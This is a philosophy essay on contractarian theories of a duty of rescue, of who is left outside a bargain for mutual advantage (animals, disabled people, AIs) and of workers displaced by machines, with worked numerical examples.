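The second half of the dilemma is a problem for Narveson because he once describes bargainers as not knowing which side they represent. Other contractarians can avoid it because, as Arneson (1992) notes in *Property Rights in Persons*, strong restrictions on what bargainers know don't belong in a contract theory based on self-interest. The first half seems less decisive where people are roughly equal in their power to do harm. A poor man who could never help a rich man may still be able to burn down his house, so the rich man has a reason to accept a ban on harm, and that reason doesn't extend to a duty of aid. Where power is very unequal, Gilabert seems right that the same reasoning threatens both the ban on harm and the duty of aid.

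Many people will reject Narveson's conclusion because it seems obvious that we owe a drowning stranger something. Davis (2024), who thinks we owe strangers nothing, regards such intuitions as almost worthless evidence and argues that we should accept whatever our favoured theory implies about the case. A contractarian who follows this advice can add a moderate duty of aid only by showing that the parties would gain from it, not just because the theory looks harsh without one.

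### Aid as insurance

The parties might gain from a duty of aid as people gain from insurance. Some countries legally require people near an emergency to help if they can do a great deal of good with little risk and a tolerable burden to themselves. Arneson cites a count of sixteen European countries that had such a duty in 1969. He thinks these laws are plausibly in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will need help, and he doesn't regard them as notably redistributive.

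Suppose a rich householder and a poor fisherman live on the same stretch of coast. A rescue saves the person in trouble from a loss of 100 and imposes a loss of 10 on the helper. Each year, the householder needs rescue with probability 0.01 and the fisherman with probability 0.2. Assume for now that neither will help the other unless they agree on a duty to do so, and that nobody else will help them.

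Under a mutual duty, the householder can expect to gain 0.01 × 100, or 1, a year from being rescued and to lose 0.2 × 10, or 2, from rescuing others. He refuses because this leaves him with a net loss of 1 a year. The table shows how this changes as rescues become less burdensome.

| Cost of a rescue | Householder's benefit | Householder's cost | Householder's net gain | Fisherman's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
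| **10** | 1 | 2 | −1 | 19.9 |
| **5** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 19.95 |
| **0.1** | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 19.999 |

The householder gains from the duty if the rescuer loses less than 5 in a rescue. If each man can carry out his duty by sending a machine, and loses 0.1 by doing so, both are better off with the duty than without it.

More generally, let L be the loss that a rescue averts and c its cost to the helper. If a party needs rescue with probability p and the other needs it with probability q, the party gains from a mutual duty when

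L / c > q / p

The fisherman is 20 times as likely to need rescue as the householder, so the householder wants the benefit of each rescue to be at least 20 times the burden of carrying it out. Only rescue by machine meets this condition, because its benefit is 1,000 times the burden, compared with 10 times for rescue by hand. If two people are equally likely to fall ill, they both gain from a duty to help whenever the benefit exceeds the burden.

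This partly answers Lomasky's question about why the rich would accept even a weak duty. They have little reason to accept a general duty of charity, but they do have reason to accept a duty to perform easy rescues from dangers they also face. Ordinary morality contains a similar duty, which lets people help someone who is drowning without first calculating the odds or negotiating. *Resource-Rational Contractualism* proposes that people use rules of thumb to find mutually beneficial arrangements without bargaining every time. A rule of helping when the need is great and helping is easy could be one of these.

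Insurance works only if people don't know too much about their own future. If neither man knew which of the two he was, each would expect to gain 9.45 a year from the duty, even if the rescuer lost 10 with each rescue. But if the householder knew for certain that he would never fall into the sea, the duty wouldn't be worth having for him, however little he lost with each rescue. Gauthier assumes his bargainers know all the relevant facts, but Arneson sees no good reason for this assumption and says Gauthier doesn't apply it consistently. An AI that could predict accidents very accurately would make it harder to agree on a duty of aid, because people at low risk would know it.

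*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* rejects the idea that citizens owe each other rescue under a social contract for mutual protection. It holds that rescue is a duty of justice that arises directly when a rescuer physically encounters someone in danger. A tourist visiting the coast for an afternoon shows why one might prefer this view. She will probably never be there to rescue anyone in return, but most people would say she has as strong a claim to rescue as a resident. A contractarian could cover her through an agreement between towns whose residents visit one another, but her claim would then depend on that agreement.

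### When the rich party owns the boat

The calculation so far assumes that nobody will rescue the householder unless he accepts the duty. Now suppose that he owns the only rescue boat on the coast. It will come for him whether or not it comes for anyone else, so he already has the benefit of 1 a year. Promising to rescue the fisherman would add nothing to that benefit and would make the householder worse off by 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 a year. The loss is tiny, but a self-interested owner has no reason to accept it. The Lockean proviso doesn't give the fisherman a claim to rescue either, since the owner didn't put him in the sea.

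Reducing the burden of the rescue can't solve this problem, because with any burden at all, the owner loses something and gains nothing. If the rescue imposes no burden, he is indifferent and has no reason to accept or refuse the duty.

Whether the owner must accept the duty depends on what a contractarian means by mutual advantage. Gilabert points out that Narveson seems to shift between two standards. On the stronger standard, a rule has to make everybody better off, so a duty that leaves the owner no better or worse off fails. On the weaker one, somebody has to gain and nobody can lose, so the duty passes. The philosopher Per Bauhn, who isn't concerned with bargaining, treats a similar case as straightforward. He holds that if you alone can save a child's life, and can do so without losing anything yourself, the child has a right to your help.

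In practice, even if the boat costs nothing to run, the owner may not be indifferent to promising free rescues, because he would give up the income he could earn by charging for them. Narveson argued for a duty of virtue on the grounds that people sometimes need help when there is no room for a commercial arrangement. But the owner of a boat with an AI on board could sell subscriptions in advance, or the AI could even ask the man in the water to agree to a fee.

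### Giving the owner a reason to agree

The obvious solution is for the fisherman to pay. He values a year's protection at 20, and providing it costs the owner 0.02, so any price in between leaves both better off. If a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to each of them, and the fisherman has enough money, Gauthier's rule divides the gain of 19.98 equally. The fisherman then pays 10.01 a year, about 500 times what the service costs. If he can spare only 2, he pays about 1.82 under the same rule. He would get a much better price if somebody else on the coast had a boat, because the two owners could undercut each other until the price was close to 0.02. The price therefore depends much more on how many people own rescue machines than on how little the machines cost to run.

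The fisherman could also offer his own services. Suppose the boat is out of order a tenth of the time, and he promises to rescue the owner by hand whenever that happens. The probability that the owner needs rescue while the boat is out of order is 0.001 a year, so the promise is worth 0.1 to him. In return, the owner lets the boat rescue the fisherman whenever it is working, and loses 0.018 by doing so. Both gain. But if the boat is out of order less than about 2 per cent of the time, the fisherman's promise is worth less to the owner than what he gives up for it. The fisherman would then have to offer something else the owner wants, such as fish or help with repairs.

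The owner might also accept the duty because he fears what people will do if he refuses. Gilabert notes that measures against poverty make the rich more secure from political upheaval, and Lomasky objects to Harman that the poor have strength in numbers even if the rich can afford armies. Harman himself allows that a threatened slave revolt could give a society reason to change its basic moral agreement. Because machine rescue would burden the owner so little, even a small threat could be enough. Suppose he would lose 1,000 in a riot. He should then accept the duty if refusing would raise the annual chance of a riot by more than 1 in 50,000. With rescues by hand, the mutual duty would leave him worse off by 1 a year on balance, so refusing would have to raise the chance by more than 1 in 1,000.

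However, an owner who can afford a rescue boat may also be able to afford machine guards, which would reduce his fear of a riot. If there are many owners, each would prefer that the others pay to keep the peace. Gilabert uses this free-rider problem to argue for compulsory contributions. Narveson thinks repeated dealings make the problem manageable, but Gilabert doubts that the rich will volunteer. Gauthier could explain why a frightened owner gives in, but he would have to call this acquiescence rather than willing compliance.

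Fellow-feeling may be enough if the helper loses very little by helping. Lomasky complains that Harman never says whether his bargainers care about anything besides their own physical and economic well-being, which could change the outcome. Suppose the owner gives the fisherman's loss of 100 a thousandth of the weight he gives his own losses. Preventing it then matters to him as much as avoiding a loss of 0.1, which is exactly what he loses by sending the boat. If he cares any more than that, he will send it. To rescue the fisherman by hand, at a loss of 10, he would have to care at least a hundred times as much.

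Gauthier can't use this motive in the bargain, since he excludes people's concern for those they are dealing with. Narveson can use it, but as a reason for leaving rescue voluntary. Leaving it voluntary seems more plausible when rescue means a loss of 0.1 than when it means a loss of 10, because far more people would volunteer. The fisherman still has reason to want a promise, since an owner who helps out of kindness can stop after a quarrel. But an owner who expects to remain kind loses very little by promising.

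### Costs that remain

All these figures depend on the cost of 0.1. The AI bears none of the costs of a rescue, but other people still do.

Some of these costs don't depend on how many people need rescue. An AI that looks for swimmers in trouble uses computing time all day, even if nobody is in the water. If the owner could have rented out that time for 3 a year, the duty costs him 3 a year even if the boat never leaves the harbour. The boat may also have other work, such as surveying the sea bed, which it has to abandon whenever someone calls for help.

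Other burdens grow with the number of people the duty covers. If the coast has 1,000 fishermen, each as accident-prone as the first, the boat makes about 200 rescues a year. The owner's running costs are then 20 a year, which he is much less likely to pay out of mild sympathy. If each rescue takes an hour, the boat is also away about 2.3 per cent of the time, so he may need it while it is rescuing someone else. If accidents happen at random times, this reduces the value of his own protection by about 0.023 a year. The loss would be larger if storms endangered many people at once, and the owner would then want to be rescued first. The parties would have to agree on an order of rescue in advance, and the fishermen might have to pay him to give up his priority.

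Liability could easily cost more than fuel. If one rescue in a thousand injures somebody, and the owner has to pay 200 for the injury, the average cost of a rescue rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The parties could reduce the owner's share by agreeing that he pays only for injuries that a well-maintained boat would have avoided. They would then have to decide whether the injured person or a common fund bears the losses from other injuries.

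Dependence mainly harms the people who receive help. Once the fishermen trust the boat, they may go out in worse weather, stop carrying flares and let their own lifeboat rot. If this doubles the first fisherman's chance of needing rescue to 0.4, it doubles what the owner spends on him. It also raises the fisherman's average loss if the owner withdrew the boat from 20 to 40 a year, which the owner could use to demand a higher price when they renew the agreement. The fishermen should therefore ask for a long notice period at the start, or keep their lifeboat in working order even if they rarely use it.

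### How far the duty extends

Lomasky has another explanation of why duties of aid are weak, based on natural rights instead of bargaining. He imagines a strong duty that requires people to help whenever the benefit to the recipient is even slightly greater than the burden on the helper. People under this duty would always be on call, and could never count on finishing anything of their own. A duty not to harm interferes less, because people can usually plan to avoid harming anyone, but they can't ensure that nobody nearby will need help.

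The boat's AI has no ends to set aside, so this argument does not justify its doing less. Its owner does have ends, and if the duty covered everything the boat could do for anyone, he would never get to use it. The parties would therefore agree to limit the boat's work for the sake of the owner, the people who pay for it and the people waiting for it, but never for the AI's sake.

Harman's theory suggests a reason to assign the duty itself to the owner. He thinks we can sensibly tell someone what he morally ought to do only if he has motives that the relevant considerations could appeal to. His example is a visitor from outer space who doesn't care at all about human life. We could call this visitor a terrible enemy, but it would be odd to say that it ought not to hurt us. An AI without interests has no such motives either. Lomasky disagrees. He thinks moral criticism makes sense unless its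 target can't understand or respond to moral reasons at all, as with a car that hits a pedestrian. The boat's AI isn't quite like the car, since it can understand a rule and correct its behaviour. But even if the AI has a duty, the fishermen still need the owner's promise, because he decides where the boat goes.

The duty covers the people whose agreement gives the owner something: those who pay, offer services in return, could make trouble, or happen to have his sympathy. A human rescuer who sees a man in the water can't easily find out whether he belongs to the scheme, which is a practical reason for a rule that covers everyone. An AI could check in a second. If the man hasn't paid and has nothing else to offer, a purely self-interested bargain doesn't require the boat to continue the rescue. Scanlon's Rescue Principle does require it, because drowning is terrible for the man and saving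 him requires only a small sacrifice from the owner, whatever the man can give in return.

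## Who is left outside the bargain

A bargain for mutual advantage gives its parties no reason to include anyone who can neither help nor harm them. That describes a great many people, such as the man in the water who has nothing to offer, and almost all animals. Cook (2015) argues in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion* that contract theories cannot avoid this problem, because they base morality on an agreement that not everyone can take part in.

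Gauthier acknowledged in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes a passage in which he advises readers who find his conclusions offensive to trust the theory over their intuitions, since he doubts that intuitions carry much weight if morality has to fit within rational choice.

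Other contractarians have drawn similar conclusions. According to Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, the German philosopher Peter Stemmer also excludes future generations and thinks the theory protects children only to a degree. Hobbes held that a mother in the state of nature may either feed a newborn or abandon it. He also let the sovereign decide whether a child born with severe deformities counts as human.

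Eggers thinks mutual-advantage theories exclude babies and animals because they lack power, meaning the ability to do something that others want to secure or to guard against. He rejects the explanation that they are excluded because they can't sign an agreement, since we can ask what a baby would accept if it could choose. The ability to keep terms matters only as part of power, because someone who can't control their own conduct has nothing reliable to offer.

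The British political philosopher Brian Barry thought Hume's account of when people need justice described actual human behavior very well. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry (1989) says it explains why victors slaughtered and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and how humans have treated other animals. But he distinguishes a rational contract for mutual advantage from what would survive impartial appraisal. Even if the strong have usually restrained themselves only when it suited them, that doesn't settle what they owed to the people they killed.

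Barry also argues that a morality of mutual forbearance can't include direct duties not to make animals suffer. People can train a dog or a horse to follow rules, but he thinks it would be anthropomorphic to call this the animal's side of a deal. Eggers is more sympathetic to the idea that animals can take part in a deal. A horse treats people who feed it differently from people who don't, and its owner may want affection that he can't get by force. However, this reasoning helps only animals whose goodwill somebody wants, and a farmer can take everything he wants from a broiler chicken without its cooperation.

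### Big and Little

One critic of Gauthier illustrates the problem with two men, Big and Little. Each can either make one happy day for himself or give two to the other, but Big can also get three by burning Little alive. If both give, each gets two days instead of one, so they seem to have an excellent reason to cooperate. But Big cares only about himself, so he burns Little for the third day. The less useful Little is to Big, the less Big needs to gain from burning him, so if Little could give him only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2.

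The Lockean proviso doesn't protect Little, although it seems designed to forbid Big from bettering his own situation by worsening Little's. Gauthier applies it only to people who hope to cooperate, and Big does better by not cooperating. Big might have agreed to a rule against burning people if he hadn't known which of the two he was, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are.

Other people might protect Little. Suppose that Meg's trade is worth x happy days to Big, and she refuses to deal with anyone who burns people. Big gets 2 + x happy days if he spares Little and 3 if he burns him, so he spares Little if x is greater than 1. If Little can give him nothing, Big can make only one happy day for himself, so sparing Little gets him 1 + x, and x must be greater than 2.

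Meg also loses her gains from the trade if Big burns Little anyway. Cook points out that people who refuse to cooperate with the inconsiderate must be strongly altruistic to accept what they lose by refusing. The philosopher Shane Courtland tried to find a self-interested reason for people like Meg to refuse. He argued that someone who torments the weak is probably an unreliable partner for the strong too, and he cited research linking violence towards animals with violence towards people.

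Eggers replies that this evidence comes from societies that teach people to protect the weak. Someone who is cruel in such a society is breaking its rules, so it's reasonable to wonder which others he will break. In a society that never had such rules, cruelty to the weak might not predict how a man would treat his equals. A slave owner, for example, could be scrupulous about paying his debts. Eggers also thinks most of us would refuse to let a man who torments cats look after our children but might still do other business with him.

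### Insurance, trust and taking turns

Lawrence Becker questioned how many disabled people have nothing to offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that many already contribute, and many more could with rehabilitation or suitable accommodation. Self-interested parties have reason to pay for this as long as they get back more than they spend. For people who will never be able to contribute, Becker proposed a social insurance scheme that provides a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it.

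The difficulty is that healthy people have reason to insure themselves but not to cover people who are already disabled. Suppose care costs $40,000 a year, and a healthy person has a 1 per cent chance of needing it. She can expect to claim $400. If 5 per cent of the members already need care, everyone has to pay

0.05 × $40,000 + 0.95 × 0.01 × $40,000 = $2,380

The healthy members could leave and set up their own scheme for $400. Even those who would pay more for peace of mind would get it from the cheaper scheme. As with the duty of rescue, everyone might accept equal terms if nobody knew their own condition, but Gauthier's bargainers know theirs. A contractualist can say that the healthy members couldn't reasonably reject the original scheme.

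Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, think contract theory leaves out disabled people because it treats the contract as hostile bargaining. They would base the contract on trust, which benefits everyone because people who trust one another need less enforcement. Disabled people can help build this trust. For example, someone who depends on carers can decide to put aside her fear of neglect or betrayal, which improves the relationship for both sides.

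This is a contribution, and philosophers who count only goods and services overlook it. But it may not give her much bargaining power, since a person who can't manage without her carers can't easily withhold her trust until they offer better terms. Newborns and people in comas can't decide to trust anyone. The argument also assumes that people who have learned to cooperate lose the disposition to cheat, which Gauthier's critics have often doubted.

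Peter Vanderschraaf instead drops the requirement that everyone contribute. As Cook describes it, we are all productive at some times and dependent on others at other times, so even a self-interested arrangement has to benefit people who aren't currently contributing. Once people accept that, they can also include someone who never contributes.

Self-interested people can sustain a custom that protects the vulnerable. Suppose a person loses 1 unit of welfare by giving help and gains 5 by receiving it. Each able person needs help once a year and gives it once, for a net gain of 4. Now suppose they also help people who can never return the favour, so that each able person helps twice a year and gains only 3. If anyone who refuses a request loses all future help, nobody has reason to refuse, because refusing would save 2 units a year but forfeit 5.

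But they could equally sustain a custom that leaves the vulnerable out, and each able person would then gain 4. *Hume and Vanderschraaf* notes that Vanderschraaf's theory allows the rules of justice to protect vulnerable people but doesn't require them to. Van Schoelandt accepts that mutual advantage can't guarantee this protection, and argues that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. He treats the likelihood of such protection as a separate question, which calls for research into the conditions that raise or lower it.

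Vanderschraaf's approach seems to fit a theory of how customs arise better than it fits Gauthier's theory. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) describes Vanderschraaf's theory as one of justice as convention. People who have inherited an inclusive convention may each have good reason to follow it, but Gauthier's parties choose their terms from scratch, and they would choose the custom that gives them 4. Cook has the opposite worry, that without a requirement to contribute, there may be no limit on who is included. An AI without interests would still be left out, because it could not benefit from help.

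### Protection through someone who cares

Andrew Cohen argues that parties to the bargain can secure protection for those who can't take part. In his example, retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she also accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If Jane later harms Rosko, she wrongs Bob by breaking their agreement, and she also wrongs Rosko, because the agreement gave him moral standing of his own. If Rosko were protected only as Bob's property, Jane would owe something only to Bob.

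In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) argues that many animals can get enough standing in this way to require what we commonly call decent treatment. He accepts that some beings may have more standing than others.

Bob may have to give up some of his grain to have Rosko protected. Suppose he and Jane are dividing a surplus of 12 units of grain, and would otherwise take 6 each. Protecting the dog is worth 3 units to Bob and is a loss of 1 to Jane, perhaps because Rosko chases her hens. The agreement is now worth 14 units in all, and Gauthier's rule gives each of them a gain of 7. Jane gets 8 units of grain, less the 1 she loses by putting up with the dog, and Bob gets 4 units of grain plus the 3 that Rosko's safety is worth to him. Both gain more than the 6 they would have had otherwise, but Bob has given up 2 units of grain to protect Rosko. If he had valued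 the dog's safety at less than 1 unit, they would have agreed to leave Rosko unprotected.

Julia Tanner objects that this makes Rosko's standing depend on what other people happen to care about. Parties may protect only certain kinds of animal, and only when doing so doesn't conflict with their own interests. If Bob loses interest in Rosko, he and Jane can both gain by dropping the clause. Cohen (2008) accepts some of this in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, saying that the terms can change as the contractors or their circumstances change, and that an animal's advocates may have too little bargaining power to win it any protection.

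Concern for animals is also uneven. Barry observes that people's sympathy goes mainly to pets and similar animals, and much less to those they classify as food, game or pests. He adds that most of the suffering people inflict on animals is a by-product of seeking profits or publications, so a general dislike of cruelty won't prevent much of it. Cook objects that even someone protected by such concern lacks the standing of a party, because she can't reject a principle based on her own interests.

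Contractarians disagree about whether they may appeal to such concern. Stemmer counts only interests that all the parties share, and not everyone cares about animals. Eggers answers that people don't need to share an interest in order to bargain over it. A cherry grower who wants pears and a pear grower who wants cherries have an especially good reason to trade. He concludes that excluding altruistic interests is an additional commitment, which contractarians could give up. They would then need to find out how many people care about whom, and how much, to say whom the bargain protects.

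A strict contractarian, who excludes all concern for others, can't use Cohen's argument. But Gauthier's restriction covers only concern for the people one is dealing with, so on a narrow reading Bob may still insist on the dog's safety.

### Rules for treating an AI

Excluding someone from the bargain is a serious objection to contractarianism when that person has something to lose. The AI in the rescue boat has nothing to lose, so it has no claims, and leaving it out of the bargain does it no injustice.

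The parties may still want rules about how people treat the boat, if only to protect the owner's property and the bathers who depend on it. Cohen gives a similar example of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard whose saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes. Even if people owe the lizard nothing, they may agree not to destroy Gila monsters for no reason.

Some people may also want a rule against abusing machines that talk like people, because they find the abuse upsetting to watch or fear that it encourages cruelty to humans. Immanuel Kant made the second argument against cruelty to animals. A contractarian can accept such a rule if the parties gain from it. But the duty can't be owed to the AI the way Jane's duty is owed to Rosko. If Jane promises Bob to be polite to his harvesting machine and then swears at it, she has wronged Bob but not the machine.

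In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. As Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, the ban covers only extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that they are not conscious and do not suffer.

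A contractarian doesn't need to settle that dispute to explain the ban. Anthropic has something its customers want, and it has made this rule a condition of getting it, just as Bob did for Rosko. Suleyman's other objection, which TechSpot reported in December 2026, matters more to the parties. He called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. If he's right, training models this way could harm everyone. But this is mainly an objection to what developers teach their models, and a company can forbid its customers to be cruel to a model without teaching the model that it has welfare to protect.

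How bad it would be to exclude the models depends heavily on their moral status. Suppose a future AI could suffer but had no way to refuse work or make trouble. It would be in the same position as the broiler chicken, and a strict contractarian would leave it out of the bargain as she does the rescue boat's AI. It would then have protection only if some party to the bargain cared about it or had another reason to want it treated well.

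### People whom machines replace

An AI without interests can still exclude people from the bargain. Suppose a farmer can harvest 10 units of grain alone, or 16 with the help of a farmhand, Dan. Dan has nothing else to live on, so his initial position is 0. Their cooperation produces a surplus of 6, and each gains 3.

Suppose the farmer could use a machine that does all of Dan's work. If the machine costs 1 unit to run, the farmer can have 15 units without Dan. Hiring Dan instead adds only 1 unit, so the two men have 1 unit to divide. The table shows what each man gets for machines of different costs.

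| Cost of running the machine | Farmer with the machine | Surplus from hiring Dan | Farmer ends with | Dan ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No machine available** | – | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| **4** | 12 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| **1** | 15 | 1 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| **0.1** | 15.9 | 0.1 | 15.95 | 0.05 |

Dan still does the work in every row, so the machine doesn't need to be used. Its availability improves the farmer's alternative to hiring him. Because the harvest is still 16 units, the farmer gains whatever Dan loses.

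When the machine costs 0.1, Dan is still barely a party to the bargain. If the land under his cottage could grow 1 unit of grain, the farmer would do better without him. Gauthier's proviso wouldn't protect Dan, because the farmer would no longer have a reason to cooperate with him. Dan would then be in Little's position, although he is as strong and capable as before.

Two works from 2025 argue that something like this could happen to most people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI seizes power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil, which can leave a country's people poor because a government that lives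 on oil revenue has little reason to invest in them. Companies and governments that live on the output of AI might have equally little reason to invest in anyone.

These predictions about incentives could be wrong. People might find new work, since comparative advantage can make it worthwhile to hire them even for jobs that machines do better, although the pay might not cover their food. Many people also own homes, savings or shares, which keep their value even when their owners' labour loses value. And people do valuable work that markets hardly measure. Van Schoelandt cites Michael Moehler on unpaid and underpaid work such as caring for relatives and volunteering.

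Both works treat the loss of influence as a disaster to prevent, and neither concludes that people who lose their economic value also lose their moral claims. That conclusion follows only if moral duties are the terms of a bargain for mutual advantage. Van Schoelandt notes that what such theories prescribe depends on how productive people are, and that in a modern economy many people may produce little surplus while others produce vast amounts. One can accept the works' predictions and still avoid the moral conclusion by rejecting the theory. Keeping the theory and hoping that the predictions are wrong leaves people's moral claims dependent on how the labour market develops.

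Contractarians have often argued against oppression on the grounds that the oppressed would be useful partners. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills describe agreements among men to dominate women, and among white people to dominate everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contractarian can call these agreements irrational because they exclude people who are worth cooperating with. This argument weakens if the dominant group can get the same benefits from machines.

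### What could keep them in the bargain

People whom nobody needs may still be able to cause trouble, which gives others a reason to bargain with them. Even a strict contractarian can accept this reason, since it relies only on other people's fear. But a strike, the usual threat from workers, does little harm to an owner who doesn't need them. Displaced workers could still riot or damage the machines, unless other machines stop them. The argument also does little for people who were already too frail to cause trouble.

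Dan would do better to use his bargaining power before he loses it. While the farmer still needs him, he can demand half ownership of any machine that replaces him, with neither of them allowed to use it without the other's consent. If the machine takes 0.1 units to run and raises the net harvest from 10 to 15.9, the two owners split the gain of 5.9 equally. Dan gets 2.95 units without working, compared with 0.05 if he worked without a share in the machine. A strict contractarian can recommend this because it gives Dan something the farmer will still want. But it works only if Dan sees the machine coming and the farmer can neither wait for it nor take Dan's half by force once it arrives.

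Workers who don't know which of them will lose their jobs could also insure one another, in a version of Becker's scheme. Those who kept their jobs would support those who lost them. But if machines replaced all the workers, no workers would be left to pay in. The owners of the machines would have to contribute, and they have little to gain from insuring against a loss they don't expect to suffer.

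Most displaced people would still have votes and legal rights, and a majority could tax the owners. Whether these count depends on where the bargain starts. In his 1983 lecture, Gauthier lets people bring only their natural assets, which don't include a vote. James Buchanan would start from what people actually hold, so votes and rights could count, but only as far as their holders could defend them if negotiations failed. Drago and Laine give some reason for hope by pointing out that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has used the oil money largely for its citizens' benefit. But such institutions rely on officials and police officers to carry out what voters decide. If machines do that work as well, the power of people's votes will depend heavily on who controls the machines.

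Family feeling and sympathy could also protect many people. Suppose Dan's daughter owns a mill that the farmer needs, and she refuses to grind his grain unless he lets her father stay in the cottage. Dan then has derived standing, like Rosko. A strict contractarian can't count the daughter's concern. Gauthier perhaps can, but then her love would, strangely, count only once Dan is too useless to be a party alongside her. A farmhand with no relatives or friends among the owners would have to rely on strangers' kindness, and Barry's remarks about animals suggest that this may not reach very far.

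Finally, a contractarian can say that the bargain is only one part of morality. Hume thought we owe humane treatment even to creatures to whom we don't owe justice, and Scanlon limits his theory to one part of morality. On this view, the farmer may have no duty of justice to Dan, but it would still be terribly wrong to let Dan starve. This seems the most plausible defence, because Dan can suffer as much as he could when he was useful. But a strict contractarian who wants to derive all of morality from self-interest can't use it. Other contractarians can, but they have to explain Dan's claim in some other way, and they can't use the bargain to answer a farmer who cares about nobody else and asks why he should honour that claim.
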